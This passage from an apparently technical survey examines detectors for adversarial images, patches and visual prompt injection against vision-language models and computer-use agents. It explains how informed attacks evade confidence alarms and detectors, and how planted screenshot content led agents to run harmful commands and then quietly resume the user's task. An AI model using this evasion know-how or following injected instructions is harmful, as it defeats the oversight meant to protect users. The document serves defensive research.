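Tramèr examined a 2021 detector with a clean error of 5% and a false positive rate of 20%, which missed up to 19% of attacks at a distance of 4 on CIFAR-10. These figures give a robust accuracy of at least 56%, which implies a classifier with the same accuracy at distance 2. The best known classifier reached 10%. Of the 14 published detectors Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed, though none of their designers had claimed this. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack.

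The theorem requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which the step from 4 + 4 to 8 relies on. The usual measure of a visible patch's size doesn't obey it, so the theorem does not extend directly to adversarial patches.

### Asking an irrelevant question

Detectors for VLMs can use parts of the model that older image classifiers lack. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *PIP*, used the language model's attention to the image. They worked mainly with InstructBLIP, an open VLM that passes 32 image vectors to its language model. PIP works in five steps:

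1. Take 5,000 clean photographs and make an attacked copy of each.
2. Show the VLM each of the 10,000 images with the question "Is there a clock?"
3. As the model produces the first word of its reply, record the attention that each of the language model's 32 layers gives to each of the 32 image vectors. Each layer has 32 attention heads, and PIP keeps only the highest value among them. This gives an attention map of 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers.
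4. Train a linear classifier to separate the clean maps from the attacked ones. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold.
5. For each new image, ask about the clock in a separate run and classify the resulting map.

Neither the presence of a clock in the picture nor the model's reply matters. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that yes/no questions produce similar attention maps across most clean photographs, while counting and open questions produce more varied ones. A regular pattern makes departures easier to spot. A rough detector using only two of the 1,024 numbers had a recall of 90% and a precision of 86%.

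The table shows PIP's results on a balanced test, with equal numbers of attacked and clean images, and on a test with ten clean images for each attacked one. The training photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Some attacks targeted the language model's output and others the vision encoder. Recall is from the balanced test.

| Clean images | Attack | Recall | Precision, 1 to 1 | Precision, 10 to 1 |
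|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Language model's output | 96.5% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| COCO | Language model's output, unfamiliar method | 97.8% | 99.0% | 90.8% |
| COCO | Vision encoder | 100% | 90.9% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet | Language model's output | 93.8% | 90.4% | 48.7% |
| ImageNet | Language model's output, unfamiliar method | 95.8% | 90.6% | 49.2% |
| ImageNet | Vision encoder | 100% | 90.9% | 50.0% |

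PIP caught most attacks even when they differed from those in its training data. It also caught 98–100% of images that other researchers had made to fool commercial models. Zhang and colleagues trained PIP on perturbations of up to 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale, and its recall fell on weaker attacks, to 83% at a strength of 4 and 38% at a strength of 2.

The false positive rate was about 1% in the first two rows and 10% in the other four. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to attacks that differ from the training attack, but that can't fully explain it, because only clean images can produce false positives. In the ImageNet rows, the rate was 10% whichever attack they used. A more likely cause is that the clean images differed from those in training, which would be a problem for any service whose users upload all kinds of pictures.

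PIP is good evidence that a VLM's activations can contain a clear trace of tampering even when its answers do not. InstructBLIP still answers the user's question incorrectly, and only the added classifier flags the tampering. PIP reports no test against an attacker who knew about the clock question.

### When one image in 1,000 is attacked

Even the ten-to-one test assumes that attacks are common. A public service might receive one attacked image in 1,000. Precision then depends on the recall r, the false positive rate f and the share π of images that are attacked:

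precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose the service receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are attacked. With a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 10%, PIP catches all 100 attacks and also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 clean images. Precision is 100 / 10,090, or about 1%, so a person reviewing every flagged image would check about 100 clean ones for each attacked one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest asking two more irrelevant questions about any flagged image, such as "Is this in the United States?", and raising the alarm only if all three maps look suspicious. On ImageNet, this reduced the false positive rate from 10% to 5.7%.

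A much lower false-alarm rate is possible under controlled conditions. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) describes a detector for CLIP that averages scores from three small networks, each of which scores CLIP's activations. If the average exceeds a threshold, a separate linear classifier has to confirm the alarm. The detector caught 99.97% of successful attacks and flagged 27 of 100,000 clean images.

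This is what each detector would do with the 100,000 images:

| Detector | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP, one question, ImageNet | 10% | 100 | 9,990 | 1.0% |
| PIP, three questions, ImageNet | 5.7% | 100 | 5,694 | 1.7% |
| PIP, one question, COCO | 1% | 97 | 999 | 8.8% |
| VoteAlign | 0.027% | 100 | 27 | 79% |

The ImageNet rows cover attacks on the vision encoder, and the COCO row covers attacks on the language model's output. To reach 90% precision, a detector that caught every attack could raise at most 11 false alarms, a rate of about 0.011%.

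VoteAlign's result may not carry over to a real service. Wan and Yang set the threshold using 50,000 clean images from the same dataset as the test, and their mathematical guarantee covers only images from the same source. PIP's false positive rate shows how much a change of source can matter. The attacks also had the same maximum strength in training and testing, and they were designed to change CLIP's answer but not to evade the detector.

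### Captioning a picture and redrawing it

An attack on a VLM usually makes the model's answer disagree with the picture. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by turning the answer back into an image. If someone has altered a photograph of a cat so that the VLM describes it as a red bus, the detector gives "a red bus" to an image generator and compares the result with the photograph the VLM was given.

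Image encoders turn both pictures into vectors, and MirrorCheck flags an attack if their cosine similarity falls below a threshold. With BLIP-2 as the VLM and ten encoders, the average similarity was 0.67 for clean images and 0.37–0.40 for attacked ones. With MiniGPT-4, the averages were much closer, at 0.58 for clean images and 0.49 for attacked ones.

In tests with 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, detection accuracy varied accordingly, from 92–99% for BLIP-2 to 82–85% for LLaVA and only 66–67% for MiniGPT-4. Three rival methods reached 85% on MiniGPT-4. Generating an image for the comparison still seems worthwhile, because using CLIP to compare the photograph directly with the text was only 51–62% accurate.

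MirrorCheck detects a mismatch between an image and a VLM's description of it, which could come from an ordinary error by the VLM as well as from tampering. It would also probably miss an altered detail. If a VLM described the £4,150 invoice as an invoice for £7,150, the generator would still draw an invoice, and most encoders would produce similar embeddings for the two pictures.

Fares and colleagues designed a second version of MirrorCheck to handle attackers who know how it works. It picks the image generator and the encoders at random for each image and slightly alters the encoders' parameters, so an attacker can't prepare for one fixed detector. When they tested it with an attack that used full knowledge of the system, accuracy was about 95% with three encoders in most settings, and above 98% with seven or more.

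But the test started from only ten pairs of images and target descriptions. A detector that misses a quarter of attacks on average would still catch all ten about once in 18 tries. The method is also slow, at about 15 seconds per image, though Fares and colleagues say a faster setting takes 1.2 seconds and is slightly less accurate.

### How much an informed attack costs a newer detector

The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) allows a rough comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks. It compares each image with 70 general text prompts in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. An attack on a CLIP-type model might change an image's similarity to "ship" without making its similarities to the other prompts look natural.

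A small neural network receives 43 numbers that summarise the pattern. Some measure how similarity is spread across the categories, and others measure whether related prompts get similar values. Two measure how much the pattern changes when the software slightly shifts or blurs the image, and these improved detection the most.

The table gives the AUROC for separating attacked images from clean ones on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a similar set of larger photographs. It includes a plain confidence alarm, which uses only the model's highest probability for any category.

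| Dataset and attack | Confidence alone, fixed attack | Response profile, fixed attack | Response profile, informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, many small steps | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, optimised change | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, slight warping | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| STL-10, many small steps | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| STL-10, optimised change | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| STL-10, slight warping | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

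The drop is large, although the last two columns are only roughly comparable because the informed attacks come from a separate experiment. At an AUROC of 0.8, an attacked image gets a lower score than a clean one in a fifth of all pairs, which would produce far too many false alarms if attacks were rare. Four older methods did worse under informed attack, with averages between 0.65 and 0.75. These figures may also be optimistic because the designers chose the attack themselves, and Tramèr points out that designers who test adaptive attacks often make them too weak.

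Confidence alone was an inconsistent detector, even when the attacker did not try to evade it. For the optimised change, its AUROC was 0.63 on STL-10 and close to 1 on Tiny-ImageNet, another set of small photographs, so a test on Tiny-ImageNet alone would make it look nearly perfect.

### Changing the confidence but not the answer

So far, the attacker has wanted to change the model's answer, and any effect on its confidence has been incidental. An attacker can also target the confidence itself. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes ways to raise or lower an image classifier's confidence without changing the predicted label.

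Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, found the same weakness in four open VLMs with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They changed pixel values by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale and kept only the changes that left every character of the model's answer the same. They tested seven confidence scores, including token probability, probes on the model's activations and a measure of how stable the answer is.

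Before the attack, the typical confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.83, depending on the model and the questions. After the attack, the typical AUROC was 0.09 or lower in all 12 combinations of model and question set, meaning that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in fewer than one pair in ten. Of the 84 individual results, 83 were below chance.

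This was a worst case, in which the attacker knew which answers were right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried an attacker who didn't know, and instead lowered high confidence and raised low confidence. For the two scores they tested this way, AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, still worse than guessing.

The model's output probabilities don't fully determine what one of the probes reads. When the researchers also limited how much the attack could change those probabilities, including the ones for words the model didn't choose, 62% of the effect on that probe remained.

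Many systems use confidence as a gate, accepting confident answers and sending the rest to a person. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a gate to let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, the gate accepted up to 85% of the wrong answers it had previously stopped. After adjusting for how often each model is normally wrong, they found that when the attack targeted the gate directly, the accepted answers were less accurate in all 12 combinations than the model's answers would have been with no gate.

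They tried two remedies. First, they trained probes to ignore the attack, but these probes performed much worse on clean images. For example, one probe's AUROC under attack rose from 0.06 to 0.39, while its AUROC on clean images fell from 0.87 to 0.63. Second, they had another VLM judge the answer. Its AUROC was 0.66 on clean images and 0.57 on images attacked to fool only the first model. When the attacker also had full access to the second model, its AUROC fell to 0.29.

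The absence of an uncertainty alarm is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with an image. Dark and blurred photographs can make a confidence score fail by accident, but here the attacker controls whether it fails. The attacker can also trigger false alarms by lowering the model's confidence in correct answers, which could hide a real warning among false ones or persuade staff to switch the alarm off. MirrorCheck would probably not help against this kind of attack, because it relies on an image generated from the model's answer, and the attack leaves that answer unchanged.

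The attack has limits. On long answers, the activation probes for two of the four models stayed above chance, and the researchers could not explain why. They did not test scores that compare several sampled answers, such as semantic entropy. The attacker also needs full access to the model's parameters and control over the exact pixels it receives, and the changes did not transfer well between models. Heavy JPEG compression reduced the range over which the attacker could move the confidence by between a quarter and two thirds. A company that keeps its model private and recompresses every upload is therefore harder to attack this way than one that runs an open model on images without recompressing them.

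## Adversarial patches

Unlike the pixel noise of an adversarial perturbation, an adversarial patch is confined to one region, where the attacker may put anything. People can usually see the result, although they may not recognise it as an attack. (These patches are unrelated to the small squares into which a vision encoder cuts an image.)

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a printed sticker. VGG16, an image classifier, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put the sticker on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence.

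Brown and colleagues optimised the sticker over many scenes, positions, sizes and rotations at once, so an attacker doesn't need to control the exact pixels that reach the model. A picture of a real toaster worked much less well than the sticker. The researchers suggest that classifiers learn to name the most salient object in a picture, and that the sticker is more salient than any real object. The sticker sometimes worked in an app they hadn't designed it for, but only when it filled much of the image.

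An alarm triggered by low confidence would have missed the toaster patch, because "toaster" scored higher than "banana". Some patches do lower confidence. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) shows infrared images of people that CLIP labelled "person" with a probability of at least 96%. When a patch was added, CLIP chose labels such as "zebra" and "frisbee" at 50–93%. A threshold of 95% would separate the patched examples from the clean ones, but it would also reject most of the clean examples shown for a second network.

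### Looking for unusually busy regions

One way to find a patch is to look for a region that differs from ordinary scenery, for instance in its image entropy. Image entropy applies the entropy formula to pixel values instead of a model's answers. A small window in which 16 brightness values are equally common has an entropy of 4 bits. Adversarial patches tend to be dense with varied detail, which gives them higher entropy than a plain wall.

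*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a detector called Jedi that slides a window over the image and marks regions of high entropy. A small neural network then completes the outline of the suspected patch, and Jedi paints over it. Jedi detected 90% of patches on average, compared with 75% and 65% for two other detectors.

But gravel, leaves and patterned carpets can also have high entropy. A low threshold flags them, and a high one misses less busy patches. *PAD* (2024) points out that choosing the threshold requires prior knowledge of the clean images and the patches. *SpaNN* (2025) tested this on 3,334 photographs with one, two or four patches added, and found that entropy separated attacked images from clean ones only at suitable thresholds. An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to make a less busy patch, or put the patch against a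 busy background.

*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) slides a mask over an image and measures the entropy in the model's confidence as the mask moves, to judge whether the image has been attacked.

### Covering each region in turn

Masking can also provide a guarantee. McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, developed an early version for image classifiers. The simplest rule, which *MRCert* (2026) restates, has three steps:

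1. Choose a set of masks so that any patch up to a given size fits entirely inside at least one of them.
2. Classify the whole image, then classify a copy with each mask applied.
3. Raise the alarm if any masked copy gets a different class from the whole image.

If the model assigns the true class y to every masked copy of a clean image x, then any single patch within the size limit that causes a wrong answer on x is guaranteed to raise the alarm.

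To see why, suppose that a patch turns x into x′ and the model gives x′ a wrong class. Some mask M covers the whole patch. Since x and x′ differ only under that mask, their masked copies are identical, so

f(x′ with M) = f(x with M) = y, but f(x′) ≠ y.

The model's prediction for the masked copy differs from its prediction for the whole image, and the detector flags the mismatch. This works regardless of what the patch contains or what the attacker knows, so the adaptive attacks that defeated the noise detectors can't evade it.

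For example, if a photograph is divided into 7 × 7 squares and a patch covers at most 2 × 2 of them, nine masks of 3 × 3 squares are enough to ensure that one covers the whole patch. The masks start at rows and columns 1, 3 and 5, so a patch in columns 4 and 5 fits inside a mask over columns 3 to 5. The table gives invented results for two photographs of bananas. If a photograph has a sticker, it is in the top right corner.

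| Masks | Easy photo, clean | Easy photo, "toaster" sticker | Hard photo, clean | Hard photo, "cucumber" sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | banana | toaster | banana | cucumber |
| Top left, centre, right | banana, banana, banana | toaster, toaster, banana | banana, banana, cucumber | cucumber, cucumber, cucumber |
| Middle row | all banana | all toaster | all banana | all cucumber |
| Bottom row | all banana | all toaster | all banana | all cucumber |
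| Alarm? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the easy photograph, the top right mask covers the sticker, and the model recognizes the banana. In the hard one, the same mask hides the stem, and the model mistakes the rest for a cucumber. An attacker who puts a "cucumber" sticker over the stem can make the model label every copy "cucumber". The rule then flags the clean photograph but not the attacked one. The guarantee doesn't cover the hard photograph because it doesn't meet the condition.

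McCoyd and colleagues made their version less sensitive to isolated mistakes. Their masks are large enough that, wherever a patch is, there is a 3 × 3 block of neighbouring mask positions that each hide it completely. The basic detector raises the alarm only if all nine predictions in one block agree on one class and all nine in another block agree on a different class.

### What the guarantee costs

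Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and that the guarantee covers. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared the simple agreement rule with its own method, HiCert, for patches covering about 2% of the image.

| Images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, agreement rule | Certified accuracy, HiCert |
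|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects) | 82.5% | 69.3% | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 90.2% | 75.0% | 88.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.5% | 74.3% | 91.7% |

HiCert adds a second alarm, which goes off if the model's confidence on any masked copy is below a threshold (0.8 in the table). Suppose the model had labeled the hard photograph's masked copy a cucumber with a confidence of only 0.55. The mask hides the sticker, so the sticker can't change that confidence, and HiCert raises the alarm even though the model gives all the copies the same label. Here low confidence is a provable sign of an attack, at least for images on which every wrongly classified masked copy has low confidence.

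The tradeoff is that HiCert raises more false alarms. On ImageNet, it flags 49% of the clean images that the model classifies correctly, while the agreement rule flags 16%. The share of images that are correctly classified, covered by the guarantee and free of false alarms is 42.4% with HiCert, down from 69.3% with the agreement rule. HiCert's certified accuracy of 82.0% is therefore much higher than the share of images a system could process without interruption.

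Even the agreement rule would be hard to use where attacks are rare. It flags about 24% of all clean ImageNet images, including some that the model misclassifies. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, it would flag about 240 clean images for each attacked one.

Zhou and colleagues attacked the agreement rule with actual patches and defeated it on almost all the ImageNet images it could not certify. HiCert is therefore worth using, despite its false alarms, in some safety-critical systems where a person or a slower program can check each warning.

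Each mask also requires another run of the model. McCoyd and colleagues moved a 7 × 7 mask one pixel at a time across images of 28 × 28 pixels, which produced 484 masked copies of each image. Moving the mask in larger steps produces fewer copies but requires a larger mask. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels and a patch of 32 × 32, a 64 × 64 mask can move 33 pixels at a time. That gives six positions in each direction, or 36 masked copies, but the mask hides 8% of the image in each copy.

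The defender also has to guess how large the patch could be. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains that if the patch is larger than the mask, no masked copy of the image hides it completely. The model may then be wrong on every copy. Two stickers placed far apart cause the same problem when each copy has only one mask.

### From fixed classes to open answers

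The proof requires only that identical images always produce the same answer and that the defender can reliably tell whether two answers match, so it doesn't need a fixed list of classes. A VLM can meet the first requirement if the question stays the same and the software always picks the most probable token.

The harder condition to meet is that the model must still answer correctly on every masked copy. If the question is "How much is due?", one of the masks will cover the total on the invoice, and the answer will probably change. That causes a false alarm on a clean invoice and leaves it without a guarantee. Masking works best when the evidence is spread over a large object, so it suits "What animal is this?" better than most questions about documents or screenshots.

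Researchers have made some progress on matching answers. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, add random noise to many copies of an image and use another model to group the VLM's answers by meaning. The groups can also be "harmful" and "harmless", or a robot's possible commands. The most common group is then guaranteed to stay the same for any change to the image smaller than

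R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the noise strength, p is a cautious estimate of the probability of the most common group, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In the paper's two-group analysis, the result holds as long as the grouping model is right more than half the time.

This guarantee covers faint noise but is of little use against patches. The size of a change is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, R is 0.64, whereas turning a black patch of 32 × 32 colour pixels white is a change of about 55.

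*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes SmoothVLM, a defense designed specifically for patches. It blacks out random pixels in several copies of the image and takes a majority vote on the VLM's answers. This reduced the attack's success rate to 5% or less on two VLMs, and an attack designed to account for the masking also did poorly.

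SmoothVLM's guarantee is weaker than the guarantee for covering masks because it depends on the assumption that blacking out enough of a patch's pixels usually disables the patch. Sun and colleagues observed this in tests but can't prove it for every patch. In their formal definition, the vote also depends on whether each answer matches the attacker's goal, which a real defender wouldn't know.

Jain and colleagues conclude that guarantees for a complete system, which combines images with text, writes an answer and follows instructions, remain challenging.

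### Does the model notice the patch?

The detectors above don't require the model to recognise a patch. In *Don't Lag, RAG*, Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025) asked VLMs whether an image had been attacked. On 400 photographs, half of them attacked, accuracy was 58% when the prompt explained what patches are, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 98% when the prompt also included examples of patches and attacked images similar to the one being tested.

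When the prompt told it to look for irregular regions before deciding, the model reached 91%, apparently without any examples. This suggests that the model could often see the patch but did not treat it as a sign of attack until told to look for irregularities.

The results were similar for photographs of real printed patches. Gemini 2.0, the best of the four models, was 56–63% accurate without examples and 94–98% accurate with four examples. Software that only compared each image with a library of known patches scored 57–70%, so the VLM's judgement improved accuracy a lot. Gemini still had trouble when a patch blended into a noisy background. All four models are now old, and newer ones may need less help.

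A stricter test would measure how often the model mentions the patch when asked simply to describe the image. There seem to be no published results from such a test. The infrared study collected descriptions of patched images but scored them on whether they matched the scene.

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a patch in the activations of π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. In simulation, π0.5 completed 54% of its tasks without a patch, 47% when a patch appeared three times during the task, and 26% when it appeared ten times.

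A probe on an early layer of π0.5 detected the patch in 82–85% of the steps where it was present and wrongly flagged 0.4–0.7% of the other steps. So the layer contained usable information about the patch, but the model didn't use it to protect the task.

Whenever the probe detected a patch, the researchers tried to reduce its effect by weakening an internal feature that tended to be active when a patch was present. With ten appearances, this raised the success rate from 26% to 32%. The detector was needed because weakening the feature all the time lowered success on clean images from 54% to 35%. Horiba and colleagues used only one patch for each model and leave unfamiliar attacks to future work.

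### From a screenshot to an executed command

An advertisement or picture on a web page could carry an attack on a computer-use agent, which operates software by reading screenshots. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) showed that altered regions of a screenshot could make such agents take harmful actions while looking harmless to people. These patches are a hybrid, because they cover only one region and also change its pixels only subtly. They contain no readable instructions that a text filter could find.

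*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such an attack gets toward making an agent run a harmful command, such as one that copies a private file or stops a service. The researchers put an altered picture on web pages they controlled and gave agents ordinary tasks that involved visiting those pages. They tested five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on isolated machines, with 120 cases per model.

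| Model | Produced the planted text | Software accepted it as an action | Command had its intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS always produced the planted text but never caused the intended harm, so testing its text alone would have overstated the danger. The attacks failed because it clicked the wrong places and repeated actions, which doesn't show that it recognised them. The first column also comes from tests on stored screenshots, while the other two come from live web pages, where small differences in display can weaken the patch.

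In one successful attack, the agent opened a terminal, ran the planted command and then returned to the user's task. A user who checked only whether the agent finished the task might not have noticed anything wrong.

Liu and colleagues did not report the agents' confidence, but it would probably be a poor way to detect the patches. They trained each patch towards a loss below 0.01, at which an agent typically assigns a probability of about 99% to each token of the planted text.

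They suggest several defences, including checks that each action fits the user's task, extra confirmation for sensitive commands and tighter limits on what the agent may do. They did not test any of these defences.

In their control experiment, the patch produced the planted text in 11 of 12 trials in its original position, but in none of 96 trials across eight nearby positions. Another possible check is therefore for an agent to move or crop the screenshot slightly and compare the actions it proposes for each version. This might catch these patches, but an attacker could train a patch to work in many positions, as Brown and colleagues did with their sticker.

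## Instructions written into screenshots

Most visual prompt injection is simpler than the patches that hijacked computer-use agents, which contained no readable words. Someone who controls part of a web page writes a command there, and the agent reads it in its next screenshot. For example, the attacker might add a banner with instructions for any software reading the page to cancel its task and open the settings.

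As with the instruction planted on the invoice, the agent reads everything correctly, so any uncertainty must come from the conflict between the user's request and the banner.

### When an agent is sure of the wrong action

Suppose a user asks an agent to save a document, and the agent chooses among three actions. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Screen | Save | Save a copy | Open Settings | Entropy |
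|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obvious button | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.32 bits |
| Two buttons that fit the request equally well | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1.07 bits |
| Injected banner, agent convinced | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.22 bits |
| Injected banner, agent torn | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 1.20 bits |

An alarm set at 0.8 bits of entropy would interrupt the agent when two buttons fit the request, even if nobody has tampered with the page. It would miss the banner when the agent follows it confidently, because entropy is lowest in that case. It would catch the banner when the agent is uncertain whether to follow it, so the alarm's value depends on how often real injections cause that uncertainty.

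Entropy also varies a lot during ordinary work. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) plots it token by token for text-only agents doing web research and programming. Entropy tends to jump at the start of each action and then decline, so an alarm triggered by the entropy of single tokens could go off at many normal steps.

### Legible text makes the better attack

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, measured how legibility affects an attack's success rate. They rendered 1,000 harmful requests as black text on a white background and told four VLMs to follow the instructions in the image. They varied the font size and, at 20 pixels, also rotated, blurred or otherwise degraded the text. The table shows how often the models complied.

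| Text | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20 pixels | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| 20 pixels, rotated 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| 20 pixels, heavily blurred | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| Typed, no image | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

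These are jailbreaks, in which the user asks for something the model should refuse. They show that a model is much less likely to follow an instruction it can barely read, but not how often an agent follows a stranger's text on a web page.

The researchers also looked for a measure that would predict success without running the attack. They used a separate embedding model to turn each request and its picture into vectors u and v, and calculated the distance between them after scaling both to length 1:

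d = ‖u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖‖ = √(2 − 2s),

where s is the cosine similarity. With an embedding model called JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, which corresponds to a rise in similarity from about 0.20 to 0.41. Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation between distance and attack success was between −0.71 and −0.93, depending on the embedding model and the VLM. The closer a picture was to its own text, the better the attack worked.

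Each of these correlations is based on only twelve averages and depends heavily on the smallest fonts. From 10 pixels upwards, the distance kept falling but attack success levelled off. For Claude and JinaCLIP, the published averages for those ten sizes even give a correlation of about +0.8. So distance mostly separates text a model struggles to read from text it can read. Being able to read an instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, since GPT-4o and Claude complied much more often with typed requests than with legible pictures of them.

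Blur and tiny print would make a model unsure of the words, but they also weaken the attack. Balakrishnan and colleagues didn't measure confidence, but their results suggest that the model will usually read a successful injection without difficulty, so an alarm based on uncertainty may miss it.

In a post for Cisco's blog, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues suggest using embedding distance to flag risky images. A defender would need text to compare each image with, such as a list of known injections. Comparing an image with its own transcript wouldn't help, because harmless text such as a legible cookie notice is also close to its transcript.

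### Confidence under injection

No one seems to have published measurements of entropy or confidence for agents that read a legible instruction in a screenshot. The closest evidence comes from typed text, and it supports the alarm more than the invented example does, at least at first.

In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked five models to sort news articles into four topics. They added text naming a wrong topic to each article, and counted a hijack if the model chose that topic. The models tended to be less sure of hijacked answers than of clean ones. With fifteen different injected texts pooled, low confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.92–0.93, and entropy did about as well.

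The researchers then set a confidence threshold meant to flag 5% of clean articles. The models were nearly certain of most clean answers, so the threshold was fairly low, and many hijacked answers stayed above it. In one example, a note made GPT-6 Luna file a sports article under world news with a probability of 0.73. The thresholds for the three general language models were between 0.62 and 0.72, so this answer was not flagged.

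A plain note presented an incorrect topic as verified by editors. A second version added a sentence calling the label certain. The table shows how often each note changed the answer and what share of those changes the alarm missed.

| Model | Plain note: hijacked | Plain note: missed | "Certain" note: hijacked | "Certain" note: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 36% | 100% | 95% |
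| Kimi-K3 | 31% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 30% | 53% | 100% | 99% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1% | 2 of 2 | 75% | 77% |
| Jev 1.14 | 10% | 68% | 16% | 59% |

The last two models are built only to choose among given options. For the other three, entropy-based alarms missed 93–100% of the hijacks by the "certain" note. When asked again in different words, these three models chose the attacker's label every time, so methods that compare repeated answers would probably fail too.

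Here the attacker needed only one sentence of ordinary English and didn't have to query the model or know the threshold, whereas the pixel-noise attacks on confidence required full access to the model.

A system message that marked the article as data and told the model not to follow instructions in it was a much better defence. With it, the "certain" note succeeded only 1–3% of the time on the three general models. This defence may be harder to apply to screenshots, because the banner is in the same image as the buttons the agent has to use.

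Other studies of typed injections give mixed results:

- In *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026), when an injection changed a model's decision, errors with a confidence of at least 0.8 outnumbered less confident ones in six of eight combinations of model and attack. Allowing one model to reason briefly, with fewer than 30 tokens on average, raised its accuracy on attacked inputs from 39% to 96%.
- Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested Jev on 510 cases and found that injected content shifted its probabilities but rarely made it choose the attacker's action. The probabilities may therefore contain traces of failed attacks, although a defender would need to know what they would have been without the injection.
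- *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) found that models were most uncertain when injected text told them outright to answer wrongly, and less so when it asked for an alternative answer. Both instructions leave many answers open, which may explain some of the uncertainty. A command to open the settings leaves only one.

For images, the nearest measurement concerns pixel noise. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, test what an answer depends on instead of how uncertain it is. Their software removes unusual patterns from the image's activations and checks whether the answer becomes much less probable. It also replaces the user's question with unrelated ones, such as a request for the capital of France, and checks whether the answer remains likely:

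s = average of [log p(yₜ | unrelated question) − log p(yₜ | user's question)].

The score is averaged over the first four tokens of the answer and three unrelated questions, and a high score is suspicious. In the invented example, if the user had asked for a weather report instead, the probability of "Save" might fall from 0.95 to 0.02, a score of −3.9. With the banner on screen, the probability of "Open Settings" might fall only from 0.97 to 0.90, a score of −0.07. This comparison would expose the injection even though the agent's entropy is low.

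On the development data, the two checks together flagged 99.5% of successful injections and 5.2% of clean answers. When the attacker designed images to survive the removal of the unusual patterns, 23–26% of attacks still succeeded. When the attacker also tried to keep both scores low, at most 15% succeeded, and the attack became weak even against an undefended model. Nguyen and colleagues tested only images with altered pixels, so it is unclear how well these methods would work on a readable banner. The activations for a banner might look like those for any other text, but replacing the user's question seems worth trying.

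### A probe with an AUC of 0.998

A model's activations might reveal an injection even when its output probabilities don't. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) investigated this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 80 recordings from Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks. Each recording has between 3 and 24 steps. At each step, the model received the recorded screenshot and the correct earlier actions, so it never operated a live page.

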